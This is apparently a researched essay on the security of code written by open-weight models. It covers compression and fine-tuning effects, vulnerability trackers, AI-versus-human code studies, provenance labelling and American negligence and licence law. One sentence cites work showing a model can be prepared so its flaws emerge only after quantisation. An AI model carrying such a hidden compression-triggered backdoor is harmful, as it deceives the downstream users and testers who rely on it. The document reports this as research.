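Haque and colleagues concluded that quantisation consistently increases invented names, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell by 24 points. That drop may be specific to these tasks, because on the other two sets of prompts the model's 4-bit copy invented more names than its 8-bit copy did (80% against 70%, and 60% against 51%). The milder 8-bit compression did little harm on the Stack Overflow tasks, changing the rate by less than 2.5 points for every model except the 3-billion-parameter one.

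All these rates are far above the 4% to 5% that Churilov found for larger models in 2026, though the languages and prompts were different. Haque and colleagues counted a package as invented if its web address didn't respond, but they acknowledge that Go can sometimes install such a package. This counting method could inflate every figure in the table, but it can hardly explain a jump from 41% to 96%. Spracklen and colleagues' assumption that compression makes little difference now looks doubtful for the smallest models.

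Compression also changed which real packages the models recommended. Compression to four bits raised the share of these packages with known vulnerabilities from 12.9% to 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 12.5% to 11.0% for the smallest model.

Evidence on flaws in the code itself is more limited than it appears. *Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and CodeLlama 7B at full precision and after six kinds of 4-bit compression. The scanner SonarCloud reported no security issues in the code from any version. In 2025, Afrin and colleagues found similar results for CodeLlama and DeepSeek models of up to 34 billion parameters, with at most two security warnings per model on each set of tasks, before or after compression.

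The zeros in the 2026 paper don't confirm its claim that quantisation introduces no vulnerabilities, because the tasks were ordinary programming problems. On Datta and colleagues' security-focused prompts, more than a quarter of the programs from CodeLlama and similar models were insecure. A test that finds nothing wrong with CodeLlama at full precision is unlikely to detect whether compression makes it somewhat worse. Running the same model on CWEval at 16 bits and at four bits would be more informative. Santos de Moura and colleagues used that benchmark mostly on compressed versions of the open flagships, so their results include any effect of compression but can't isolate it.

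The compression method affects whether a model's code works. On BigCodeBench, one method cut CodeLlama's share of working programs from 23% to 12%, while another raised it to 27%. The label "4-bit" on a download page is therefore a poor guide to how well a copy will write code. *Mind the Gap* (2025) showed that someone can prepare a model so that its flaws appear only after compression.

Merged models are harder to assess. Developers often make them by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes of the same base model, so a merged model has several parents, each with its own training data. Laufer and colleagues found merges much rarer than other derivatives and left them out of their analysis of family resemblance. None of the tuning and compression experiments described here included a merged model.

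Distillation can carry problems from one developer's model to another's, as with the Llama model CrowdStrike tested. But CrowdStrike looked at how the code changed when the prompt named certain groups, so we can't tell from its result whether distillation raises the flaw rate when prompts don't name those groups.

### Who could have caught the worse copy

Suppose a start-up tunes Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on 2,000 harmless comments to make it chattier, then publishes the result. A hobbyist compresses the start-up's model, a tool maker builds a coding assistant on the compressed copy, and the freelancer uses the assistant for the bicycle shop. By Wu and colleagues' figures, the flaw rate measured by Bandit rises from 3.86% to 5.11%. If these are shares of programs, 100,000 uses now produce 5,110 flawed programs instead of 3,860. The start-up's tuning accounts for the extra 1,250, and the other 3,860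 would have occurred with Alibaba's original too.

This assumes that the increase is real and that compression adds nothing to it. If the start-up had trained for eight passes, the same figures would imply 430 *fewer* flawed programs than with the original model. Without testing, the start-up could not have known which result it would get.

Alibaba could have measured the 3.86% before release. It could also have tuned its own model on a few ordinary datasets and published how much the flaw rate changed, even though it couldn't have tested a derivative that didn't exist yet. Those results would have warned the start-up that changing a model's tone can affect the security of its code.

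The start-up was in a better position to catch the problem, because it had both models and knew what it had changed. The usual check would have missed it, though, since both versions solved exactly 15.85% of the problems. It needed a security test, and a fairly large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

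programs from each model. For a rise from 3.86% to 5.11%, *n* is about 4,300. Harder tasks make the test much smaller. If 30% of the original's programs were insecure, as can happen on CWEval, the same proportional increase would bring the figure to about 40%, and 375 programs from each model would be enough. (Repeated answers to one task tend to resemble each other, so in practice the tester would need somewhat more.)

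Santos de Moura and colleagues paid at most about 0.6 cents per program to query closed models. At that price, the larger test would cost about $54 and the smaller one about $5. Running a fine-tuned or compressed copy on rented hardware would cost a different amount, but the expense probably doesn't stop people from testing. A start-up that gives a model away has little reason to look for flaws that will only harm other people.

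The hobbyist could have run the same test after compressing the model, but has even less reason to. The tool maker is a more promising party to hold responsible because it has paying customers, chose this derivative over the original, and could have compared the two before building a product. Like the network operators in Varian's proposal, the tool maker might insist on seeing a test result from the start-up if it expected to pay for break-ins. For people who use no such tool, Hugging Face could test the most downloaded coding derivatives and display their results beside the originals'.

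The freelancer and the shop's customers had almost no chance of noticing the flaw. Even after a break-in, it might be hard to find out which copy wrote the search box, because programs don't normally record which model produced them. Without that record, an investigator can't tell whether the flaw came from Alibaba's training, the start-up's comments or the hobbyist's compression.

### Why a fix doesn't reach the copies

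If Alibaba later trains a corrected version of its model, it can replace the old weights on its own page, but that doesn't change the copies people already use downstream. The start-up's model is a complete set of weights in the start-up's own account, and the freelancer's assistant runs on a compressed copy of those weights. If the start-up had published only an adapter, new users would need to get the original weights from somewhere, but anyone who already had them could carry on as before. Alibaba also can't warn everyone affected, because the model runs without contacting the company and nobody has a full list of users.

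The correction reaches the web shop's code only if the start-up repeats its tuning on the new weights, the hobbyist compresses the result, the tool maker switches to it, and the freelancer updates the assistant. If each of them does this 80% of the time (an invented figure), the correction reaches 41% of users. In a line of 40 steps, like the longest that Laufer and colleagues found, it would reach about two-thirds of users even if 99% of people at each step passed it on.

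The start-up's second round of tuning could also undo part of the correction, so somebody would have to test the new copy. Alibaba could make this easier by publishing its security test with the weights, including the original model's score on each weakness. Every tuner could then run the same test on their copy and see what had changed. Alibaba would have to publish the test early, because people who have already downloaded the model may never visit its page again.

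## AI-written flaws in real software

Unlike in laboratory tests, researchers studying software in actual use usually have to infer from traces which model wrote the code, since public records rarely show it. One public tracker had linked only 78 published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 24 March 2026, but it can detect only AI code that carries a tool's name. Comparisons between AI-written code and human programmers' code give mixed results.

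### From a published vulnerability back to a tool

The tracker, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, started counting in May 2025. It draws on public security advisories, many of which have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Unlike a CWE number, a CVE number identifies a single vulnerability.

1. A program collects advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. A commit is a saved change to a project's code.
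2. It runs `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find out where the faulty lines came from.
3. It checks those commits for traces of 40 AI tools, such as a tool's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author.
4. A language model reads the fix and judges whether the AI-marked commit really caused the vulnerability.

The program scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace only the 24%, roughly 11,200, that had a fix. The 78 vulnerabilities are about 0.7% of those. SSLab lists 43 of them as high or critical severity. In one, a program called Anchorr let ordinary users of the chat service Discord plant a script that could steal all of Anchorr's secrets.

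The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The increase could reflect more AI-written code, more tools labeling their output or closer scrutiny of a few projects. Five of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's front page concerned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

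Nobody knows how much of the scanned software AI tools wrote, so the 0.7% doesn't measure how often AI-written code has flaws. The tracker also leaves out private software. If the bicycle shop's search box leaks its customers' passwords, the flaw will probably never get a CVE number, because no one else uses that code.

AI tools also fix vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found 448 reviewed advisories where AI was credited in the work on the fix. Claude appeared in 306 of them, while 31 had only a general phrase such as "AI-assisted". According to the paper, these numbers should not be read as market shares, because some tools mark their work more consistently than others.

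### Scans of commits and pull requests

Many flaws never reach an advisory, so some researchers scan the code itself. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's name, from 6,299 fairly popular GitHub repositories. The researchers ran scanners on the code before and after each commit and counted the problems that appeared on the changed lines.

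Depending on the tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 484,366 problems, 89.3% were "code smells", mostly minor flaws that make code harder to maintain. The remaining 52,000 or so were ordinary bugs and security issues, so there were at most 17 security issues per hundred commits. Of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. This figure helps estimate *s* in the loss formula, the share of flaws that survive review, but it mostly describes code smells, which maintainers have less reason to fix.

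In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 public files credited to AI tools. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that about 12% of the files had at least one detectable weakness. This is well below the rates in laboratory tests, which is unsurprising because those tests use tasks chosen to invite flaws.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, from five commercial coding agents with those from people who worked on some of the same repositories. A program searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest one of eight types of weakness. It flagged 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's.

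Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but that comes from only 241 pull requests, which were unusually long, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for those written by people. Kraishan also points out that people choose which tasks to give an agent. If they hand over the simpler ones, the agents will look safer than they are. The data is labeled with the agent, such as Cursor or Devin, but not the model behind it.

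Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to identify AI-written code without labels by applying several detectors designed for AI-written text to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. The combined detectors classed between 25% and 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the programming language. The researchers concluded that AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes.

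The detector is too inaccurate to support this. It was right 72% of the time in testing, and its published scores imply that it would wrongly flag about 29% of human-written files. That is more than the share it flagged in Java (25%) or C (27%), so those two results could have come entirely from human-written code. The detector also found a peak in AI-written code in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

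### What people write for the same task

How much harm a model adds depends on what people would have written without it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) provides the largest comparison. It took 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects, had three models write each one again from its description, and ran the scanner Semgrep on every version. The table shows the percentage of functions with at least one security warning.

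| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Java | 3.0 | 8.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 |
| C | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 6.7 |

The OpenAI model was the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20B for C. Qwen, also open, did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in both Python and Java. DeepSeek's poor Java result comes largely from debugging code and from logs that reveal sensitive information, which together account for 62% of its warnings.

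In C, the human functions had more than twice as many high-severity warnings as gpt-oss's, 13,565 against 5,941, but they were also nearly twice as long. Per thousand lines, there were about 1.8 warnings for people, 1.5 for gpt-oss and 1.9 for Qwen, so most of the models' advantage comes from their shorter code. Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are shorter partly because they leave out error handling and input checks.

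These are old models, and the warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities. When Improta and colleagues tried the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of the tasks that had caused the most problems, the scanner found security issues in about a third of its answers. They chose these tasks for their difficulty, so that figure can't be compared with the table.

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared nine open-weight models with human answers from Stack Overflow. The 31 tasks included storing passwords, querying a database and accepting uploaded files. Rashidi collected 411 programs from the models and 117 from people, searched each one for safe and unsafe practices, and gave it a score between −1 and 1:

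$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safe practices found}}{\text{safe practices checked for}} - \frac{\text{unsafe practices found}}{\text{unsafe practices checked for}}$$

The models averaged 0.40 and the people 0.12. The comparison is uneven because ten of the tasks had no human answers, but removing those tasks hardly changes it. For the other 21, the averages calculated from Rashidi's published rates are about 0.38 for the models and 0.10 for the people.

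None of the models' 52 database programs had the web shop's problem of pasting a visitor's text into the command, while two of the eight human answers in Python did. People did better on five of the 21 shared tasks. When the task was to run a system command on a user's input, five of the models' 12 programs used a dangerous method, compared with one of seven human answers. The models also tended to fill in a secret key where a human answer left it out. Of the models' 14 Python programs that set up login cookies, 11 had the key written into the code, which is a vulnerability if the freelancer forgets to replace it.

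The human answers are easy to outperform. Many are old, and they average 14 lines of code compared with 50 for the models, so they have less room for the safe practices that Rashidi looked for. They are a reasonable baseline for a freelancer who would otherwise have copied an answer from Stack Overflow. For a freelancer who would have hired an experienced programmer, Improta and colleagues' functions are probably a better baseline.

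Model size did not predict the score well. Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion parameters, scored 0.47, about the same as Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion. Codestral, with 22 billion, scored 0.26. All eight models with more than one program in the sample scored above the human average.

### Whether anyone checks the code

The best-known experiments on programmers with AI assistants date from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. Perry and colleagues found that people using OpenAI's Codex introduced more vulnerabilities than a control group and felt more confident in their code. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that Sandoval and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote more secure code. Both studies tested assistants that suggested code to a programmer, while today's agents can write and submit a whole change.

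More recently, *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI agents' GitHub pull requests that people accepted or rejected without comment. Of these, 98.5% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. A change's effect on security made no difference to its chance of acceptance, so the people reviewing these requests do not seem to have filtered out flaws.

Maintainers look more carefully when a change is openly about security. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security pull requests from AI agents. Maintainers took longer to review these than other agent pull requests and merged a smaller share of them. But many features that can contain a serious flaw, such as a new search box, don't look like security changes.

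Reviewing this code takes up maintainers' time. In Kraishan's data, pull requests from GitHub Copilot received an average of 3.6 human reviews, and those from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for the first one. The review records cover 5% to 51% of pull requests, depending on the agent, and none of those written by people, so they don't show whether agents create more work than human contributors do.

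Agents could check their own code instead. Rashidi asked models to fix known types of vulnerability in 21 short programs. They succeeded in 77% of 131 attempts, including 27 of the 28 involving SQL injection. In another 16%, the model removed the unsafe code without adding a safe replacement. For example, it might delete a weak method of scrambling passwords and then store them as plain text. A scanner that looks only for the weak method would not flag the result.

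An agent reviewing its own work has to find the flaw first, without the information these models had that something was wrong. If it tests the search box by searching for "brake pads", the test will pass without revealing the flaw. Self-testing is likely to reduce the flaw rate only if the tests include attacks, which a tool maker could add for all its users.

### How much of the code comes from open models

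AI tools now write a large amount of code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched 180 million repositories and found about 1.13 million commits by GitHub Copilot's agent, 850,000 by Claude Code and 210,000 by Google's Jules. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) puts AI's share of all new code at about half.

These figures don't show how much code comes from open-weight models, let alone from small or old ones. Many coding tools can run on several models, so the tool's name doesn't identify the model. A freelancer who copies code from a chat window into a file may leave no trace. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 205 repositories with logged AI sessions and found that 117 had no commits marked as AI-written. Some of those sessions may not have led to any code, but a search for AI-marked commits would miss all 117 repositories.

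Missing marks could badly distort a comparison between open and closed models. As an invented example, suppose each kind writes half of all AI code with the same flaw rate, but tools mark 80% of commits from closed models and only 10% from open ones. Open models would then account for about nine of the tracker's 78 vulnerabilities and look much safer than closed ones, because fewer of their commits could be identified as AI-written.

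Even a small share of use could matter if it goes to the weakest models. Suppose small open models produce 5% of all package names and invent a quarter of them, roughly the rate Djire and colleagues measured. If other models invent 5% of theirs, the small ones would produce about 21% of all invented names.

Companies that host open models could provide part of the missing data with little effort by publishing how many coding requests each version receives. These figures would leave out models that people run on their own machines. Download counts are a poor substitute, because a downloaded model might serve a whole company or never be used.

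### Which model wrote the line

After the break-in at the bicycle shop, the code's history might show that an AI assistant wrote the search box, but probably not which model the assistant used. Without that information, the owner can't bring a claim against the model's developer, and an insurer can't charge more to shops whose code came from a worse model. As a result, neither lawsuits nor insurance prices give the developer a reason to improve the model.

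The code itself offers only weak clues about what wrote it. Rashidi trained a classifier on features such as a program's length and number of imports. It distinguished human code from model code 93% of the time, compared with 78% for always guessing "model", but it identified which of seven models wrote a program only 48% of the time. It most often confused models from the same family, so it would probably be poor at telling a derivative model from its original. Reformatting the code can also change the features the classifier relies on.

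A better solution is to record the model's identity when it writes the code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* proposes a standard AI label for commits, similar to the "Signed-off-by" line many open-source projects already use. To identify a derivative, the label would need to include a hash of the weights, which is a short code that is calculated from the weights file and changes if anyone alters a single parameter. Alibaba's original, the start-up's chatty version and the hobbyist's compressed copy would each have a different hash. The tool could calculate the hash when it loads the model and add it to every commit. For a closed model, the company would have to supply a version number.

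This would work best for hosted models, because the host knows exactly which weights it ran and could digitally sign the record, making it hard to forge. On a laptop, the freelancer could delete the label or enter a different hash, and nobody else would know. Hiding a watermark in the model's output doesn't solve this, because a user running open weights controls both the model and the server. Wang and colleagues note that watermarks need the cooperation of one or the other and are hard to trace once someone copies the code elsewhere.

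A label that correctly names the AI model used for a commit can still lead an investigator to blame the wrong model for a flaw. `git blame` shows who last changed a line, so it may identify a commit that only reformatted the code, even if the flaw is older. A person may also have edited the model's code before saving it. An investigator would need the line's full history, but a freelancer who built an online shop may have given the owner only the finished shop. The owner could ask for that history in the contract.

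Tool makers also have a reason to avoid labels, since a tool that marks its work is easier to blame. The tracker attributes eight of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on its front page to Claude Code. That may be because people use it a lot, because it writes more flaws, or because it marks its commits more reliably than its rivals do. A company that voluntarily labels its code could look worse than a competitor that doesn't, even if both have the same flaw rate. GitHub could remove that disadvantage by requiring every tool that submits code through its site to label it.

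## The "as is" licence and American negligence law

Even if the freelancer's tool had recorded which model wrote the search box, the shop's customers would still need a legal rule that makes the model's developer pay. Their main obstacle is probably American negligence law, which rarely lets people recover purely financial losses from a stranger. The licence on the weights is a lesser obstacle, because the customers never agreed to it. No American court appears to have decided whether a developer owes anything for insecure code that its model wrote.

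### What the licences disclaim

DeepSeek has released recent models under the MIT licence, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Both licences predate language models. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) add a list of banned uses to open-source terms. The RAIL licence in the table came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022.

| Licence | Warranty | Liability | Other relevant terms |
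|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None; the software comes "as is" | None for authors or copyright holders | None |
| Apache 2.0 | None; users take on the risks | None for contributors, even for negligence, unless the law requires it | Anyone may sell a warranty, but only in their own name |
| Llama 3.1 | None for the model or its output | Meta owes no lost profits or indirect damages | Users must cover outsiders' claims against Meta over their use; banned uses |
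| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | None, much as in Apache 2.0 | None, much as in Apache 2.0 | Users answer for the output and must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version; banned uses |

Llama's disclaimer mentions output, so it plainly covers a search box the model wrote. The MIT and Apache terms exclude liability for damage from using the software, which probably covers the search box too. Apache 2.0 and the RAIL licence note that the law may still impose liability for some conduct, such as gross negligence.

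The banned uses are mostly deliberate harms, such as exploiting children, and sensitive applications, such as medical advice. A freelancer who opens a web shop without testing its security breaks none of these rules. But one who kept running the weights from March after the developer had released a corrected version would arguably breach the RAIL term on updates. The developer would have to enforce that term, and has little reason to sue a user over someone else's loss.

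*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) connects the "as is" clause to the idea that people get what they pay for. Early free software developers wrote that idea into their licences, and nearly all software licences, including those for paid products, now contain a similar clause. The custom has a practical basis, since a volunteer who shares code usually earns nothing from it and has no liability insurance, while the user can read the code before relying on it.

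Users can't inspect a model the way they can inspect open-source code, because nobody can read 32 billion parameters and see that the model tends to write search boxes open to injection attacks. Users have to test the model to find that out, and the developer could do that once for everybody. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues more generally that the comparison with open-source software misleads policymakers, because an AI system has many components, each of which can be more or less open.

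### Who has accepted the terms

A disclaimer applies between the developer and whoever accepts the licence, including the hosting company, the tool maker and, if they downloaded the model themselves, the freelancer. The shop owner never accepted it, though her contract with the freelancer may limit what she can claim from the freelancer. The customers accepted only the shop's terms. So if tort law, which covers wrongs between people with no contract, gives the customers a claim against the developer, the "as is" clause can't remove it.

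Llama's terms deal indirectly with people who never agreed to them. If a customer sued Meta and won, Meta could demand the money from the user or distributor whose conduct led to the claim. The tool maker or the freelancer, either of whom could have scanned the code, would then owe Meta the money. But a freelancer could not repay a large judgment, so Meta might still bear most of it.

Licence terms also often disappear when models are built into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited the licences of 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets on Hugging Face and of 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of cases where an application used a model, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictive clauses from the model's licence. Their prototype tool, which encodes almost 200 licence clauses, could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications.

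The looser licences that Laufer and colleagues found on derivatives may also breach the original terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. Enforcement does occasionally happen, though, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and cited a section of the underlying project's licence.

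Licence drift matters less for disclaimers than for other terms. If someone relicenses a Llama derivative under MIT, its users still get an "as is" clause. But they no longer see the list of banned uses or the promise to cover claims against Meta, and Meta would have trouble enforcing terms they never saw. Meta could pursue whoever dropped the terms, if it could find that person.

### A customer sues the developer

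Suppose a customer loses 2,000 dollars to fraud after the break-in and sues the model's developer for negligence. She must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates this kind of loss.

The customer would probably fail to show that she was owed a duty of care, because her harm was financial and perhaps emotional. American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm, but it imposes no general duty to avoid causing economic loss by accident (Musser, 2025, *Software Torts and Software Contracts*). It also recognises a duty to avoid causing emotional injury only in narrow circumstances (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). If the same flaw had let an attacker change the doses in a hospital's database and a patient had died, the duty would be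 much easier to establish.

Choi cites research by the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey, who found courts allowing tort claims for economic loss after data breaches. These claims usually target the company that held the data, so they would help the customer against the bicycle shop more than against the developer, and the loss would move to the shop owner.

Ramakrishnan calls the missing duty a "remedial black hole" and suggests two ways courts could address it. They could require developers to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them, such as defrauding a customer. An insecure search box wouldn't qualify, because a programmer who wrote one by mistake would have committed neither a crime nor an intentional wrong. Courts could also extend the duty to economic harm from a model that violates people's clear safety expectations.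 That might cover the search box, since customers surely expect a shop to protect their passwords, although it is less clear what they expect of a model they have never heard of.

If a court did recognise a duty, the next issue would be whether the developer took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in 1947, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. In the terms of the loss formula, with $f_0$ as the flaw rate without the precaution, $f_1$ as the rate with it, and *B* as its cost, skipping the precaution is negligent if

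$$B < N(f_0 - f_1)\,s\,e\,H$$

In the earlier invented example, training that cost 1 million dollars cut the expected loss from 15 million to 11.25 million. Skipping the training would be negligent, because it costs less than the 3.75 million it saves. Skipping a security test that costs about 75 dollars would be even harder to excuse.

Juries also hear what other developers do. Since almost every model writes log-injection flaws, a developer whose model does so can argue that this is normal. Most models usually avoid SQL injection, though, so a developer whose model usually got it wrong would look careless. Ramakrishnan would make carelessness easier to establish by letting a case reach the jury on proof that the model clearly malfunctioned, even without other evidence of it.

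A developer who tests a model for security also creates evidence that a plaintiff can use. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. That would be a real loss, because publishing test results is one of the easiest ways to help everyone who uses the model or its code. A court can treat a failure to test as negligence, which gives companies a reason to test, but a company that never tested has no damaging results to hand over. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law isn't enough and that regulators or neutral experts should check how developers investigate risks.

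### Proving the cause

Without a record of which model wrote the code, the customer can't even choose a defendant confidently. Suppose three models write 50%, 30% and 20% of the code for shops like this one, with flaw rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. Multiplying each share by its flaw rate and dividing by the total gives the chance that a given flaw came from each model: 26%, 32% and 42%. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that her account is more likely than not, so she would fail against all three developers, including the one whose model has four times the flaw rate of the first.

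Courts have occasionally relaxed this rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), many of the women injured by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy could not tell which company had made it. California's highest court let them recover from the manufacturers according to market share. That worked because the companies sold the same drug. Models differ in how often they write flaws, so a court would have to weight each model's market share by its flaw rate, as in the calculation above, and would need trustworthy figures for both.

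Even with the right model identified, the customer must show that the developer's *carelessness* caused the flaw, since a careful developer's model would write some flaws too. If proper training would have lowered the flaw rate from $f_0$ to $f_1$, the chance that it would have prevented a given flaw is roughly

$$P = 1 - \frac{f_1}{f_0}$$

If training would have cut the rate of flaws from 20% to 15%, *P* is only 25%. On a strict reading of the more-likely-than-not rule, a developer could skip any training that removes fewer than half of the flaws and never lose a case. The customer would do better to use the rate for her particular type of flaw. If training would have cut SQL injection from 17% to 2%, *P* is 88%.

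Guido Calabresi, whose work on the cheapest cost avoider was discussed earlier, later eased this requirement as a federal judge in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a drug overdose. He ruled, roughly, that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan considers this version especially favourable to plaintiffs, but finds that American courts are often lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong.

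Open release makes proof harder still, since people who run downloaded weights need not log anything. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer a reason to choose open release, because victims will struggle to show that its model was involved. Ramakrishnan's example is a deliberate cyberattack, but the same problem arises with honest users. Under negligence law, a court can at least offset the incentive to release openly by treating the release itself as careless if the developer had no good reason for it. Strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness, does not offset the incentive in this way.

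The developer would also blame everyone who acted later. The start-up tuned the model, the tool maker skipped the scan, the freelancer didn't read the code, and the attacker committed a crime. Their actions don't automatically clear the developer, because the risk of attack is what makes a search box open to injection dangerous. Ramakrishnan describes a general duty not to enable other people's crimes carelessly, although courts sometimes make exceptions. Musser stresses that courts are reluctant to impose such duties, especially where the defendant would not be liable for causing the same loss directly. Musser's point seems stronger when a customer has lost only money.

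Even with a valid claim, few customers would hire a lawyer to recover 2,000 dollars, so they would have to sue as a group. If the developer is a Chinese company, they may also struggle to bring it before an American court or collect any damages.

### Product liability as an alternative

Product liability holds sellers responsible for defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. The law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product or a service. A federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle before an appeals court could rule on the point. A Missouri appeals court also treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in 2025.

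Ramakrishnan argues that product liability covers only harm that comes through the sale or distribution of a product, which leaves out many open-source releases. The American Law Institute's *Restatements*, influential summaries of the law that don't bind courts, can support either side. As Choi notes, one section of an older edition treats a manufacturer that gives something away in the course of business as if it had sold it, but a comment on another section would spare non-sellers from strict liability. Unlike a hobbyist who posts a compressed copy of a model, a company that releases a free model to win customers for its paid service looks much like a manufacturer handing out samples.

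Calling the model a product would still not help the web shop's customers much, because product liability law also restricts claims for purely economic loss, and its tests for defective designs and inadequate warnings are close to negligence. The injured hospital patient would gain more. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that courts and legislatures should apply different rules to different kinds of AI harm. That seems sensible for insecure code, since the same mistake can reveal a shopping list or stop a hospital from operating.

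### Whether a gift earns immunity

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that if a court finds that ordinary negligence principles apply to model developers, releasing a model for free should not exempt a developer from them. Choi traces the belief that it should to a theory about charities that American courts have largely abandoned.

In 1876, a Massachusetts court first excused a charity from paying for its carelessness. Choi reports that forty states had adopted the rule by 1938. Most dropped it from the 1940s onwards. Judges found it odd to excuse a charitable institution but not a charitable individual for the same lapse, and liability insurance had become easier to buy. Since then, a charity that runs a clinic has generally owed its patients the same care as a business would.

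Food is Choi's closest example of a donated product. Early American law gave donors of tainted food no special exemption. When charitable immunity faded, legislators worried that shops would destroy surplus food rather than risk a lawsuit, and every state passed a law to protect donors. Congress followed with the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996. It protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they cause injury through gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

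Blood donation led to a similar compromise. Early tests couldn't detect every infection, and strict liability might have bankrupted the blood banks, so nearly every state ruled it out and kept liability for negligence. Choi also cites evidence that protection from liability slowed safety improvements. By the late 1960s, for instance, researchers had developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from plasma, but it did not become common until the early 1980s.

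Choi proposes three rules for open-source code and would extend the same principles to open-weight models.

1. People who give code away would be liable for *professional negligence*, meaning a failure to follow the accepted practice of their profession, or only for *gross negligence*, which sets a minimum standard of avoiding obviously bad practice.
2. Sites that host code, such as GitHub, would have duties of their own, which might include scanning for vulnerabilities and checking contributors' identities.
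3. Academic work would be exempt if its authors published it for research, preferably on a separate site.

For models, the second rule would naturally apply to Hugging Face. The effect of the first rule would depend heavily on the standard chosen. Under a standard of professional custom, a developer who released a coding model without a security test would not be liable if skipping the test were customary. Under gross negligence, a hobbyist who forgot a five-dollar test would probably escape liability, while one who ignored repeated reports that a copy was inserting malware might not. A court or legislature could apply the professional standard to companies and the gross negligence standard to hobbyists.

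The analogies are weak on the duty of care. Bad food and infected blood injure people's bodies, so the duty was never in much doubt. The web shop's customers lost money, and Choi acknowledges that courts generally leave such losses to contract law. Even if courts reject immunity for gifts, the customers would still have to establish a duty. In another respect, their case is stronger than that of someone who ate donated food, because that person accepted the gift, while the customers didn't know it existed.

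### Control, volunteers and contracts

One objection to Choi's view is that liability should follow control. The developer gives up control of the model on release, but the tool maker still controls its own product. By this reasoning, the law should hold the tool maker responsible, as the last business to handle the model before the freelancer.

Ramakrishnan's account of open release suggests that a developer has more reason to take care before release because it can't correct copies afterwards. The developer fully controls the decision to release, and can measure the model's behaviour and train it further beforehand. Choi adds that whoever maintains a component often knows best how it breaks, and sees no obvious reason under the cheapest-avoider test to exempt open source altogether.

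Under the law on physical components, the supplier of a sound part isn't usually liable for what an assembler makes of it, but is liable if the part itself is defective. Some courts and commentators also consider which party had more expertise and could more easily fix the problem. By that reasoning, Alibaba could be responsible for flaws its original model already wrote, and the start-up for flaws that its tuning added. Telling the two apart would require testing the model before and after tuning.

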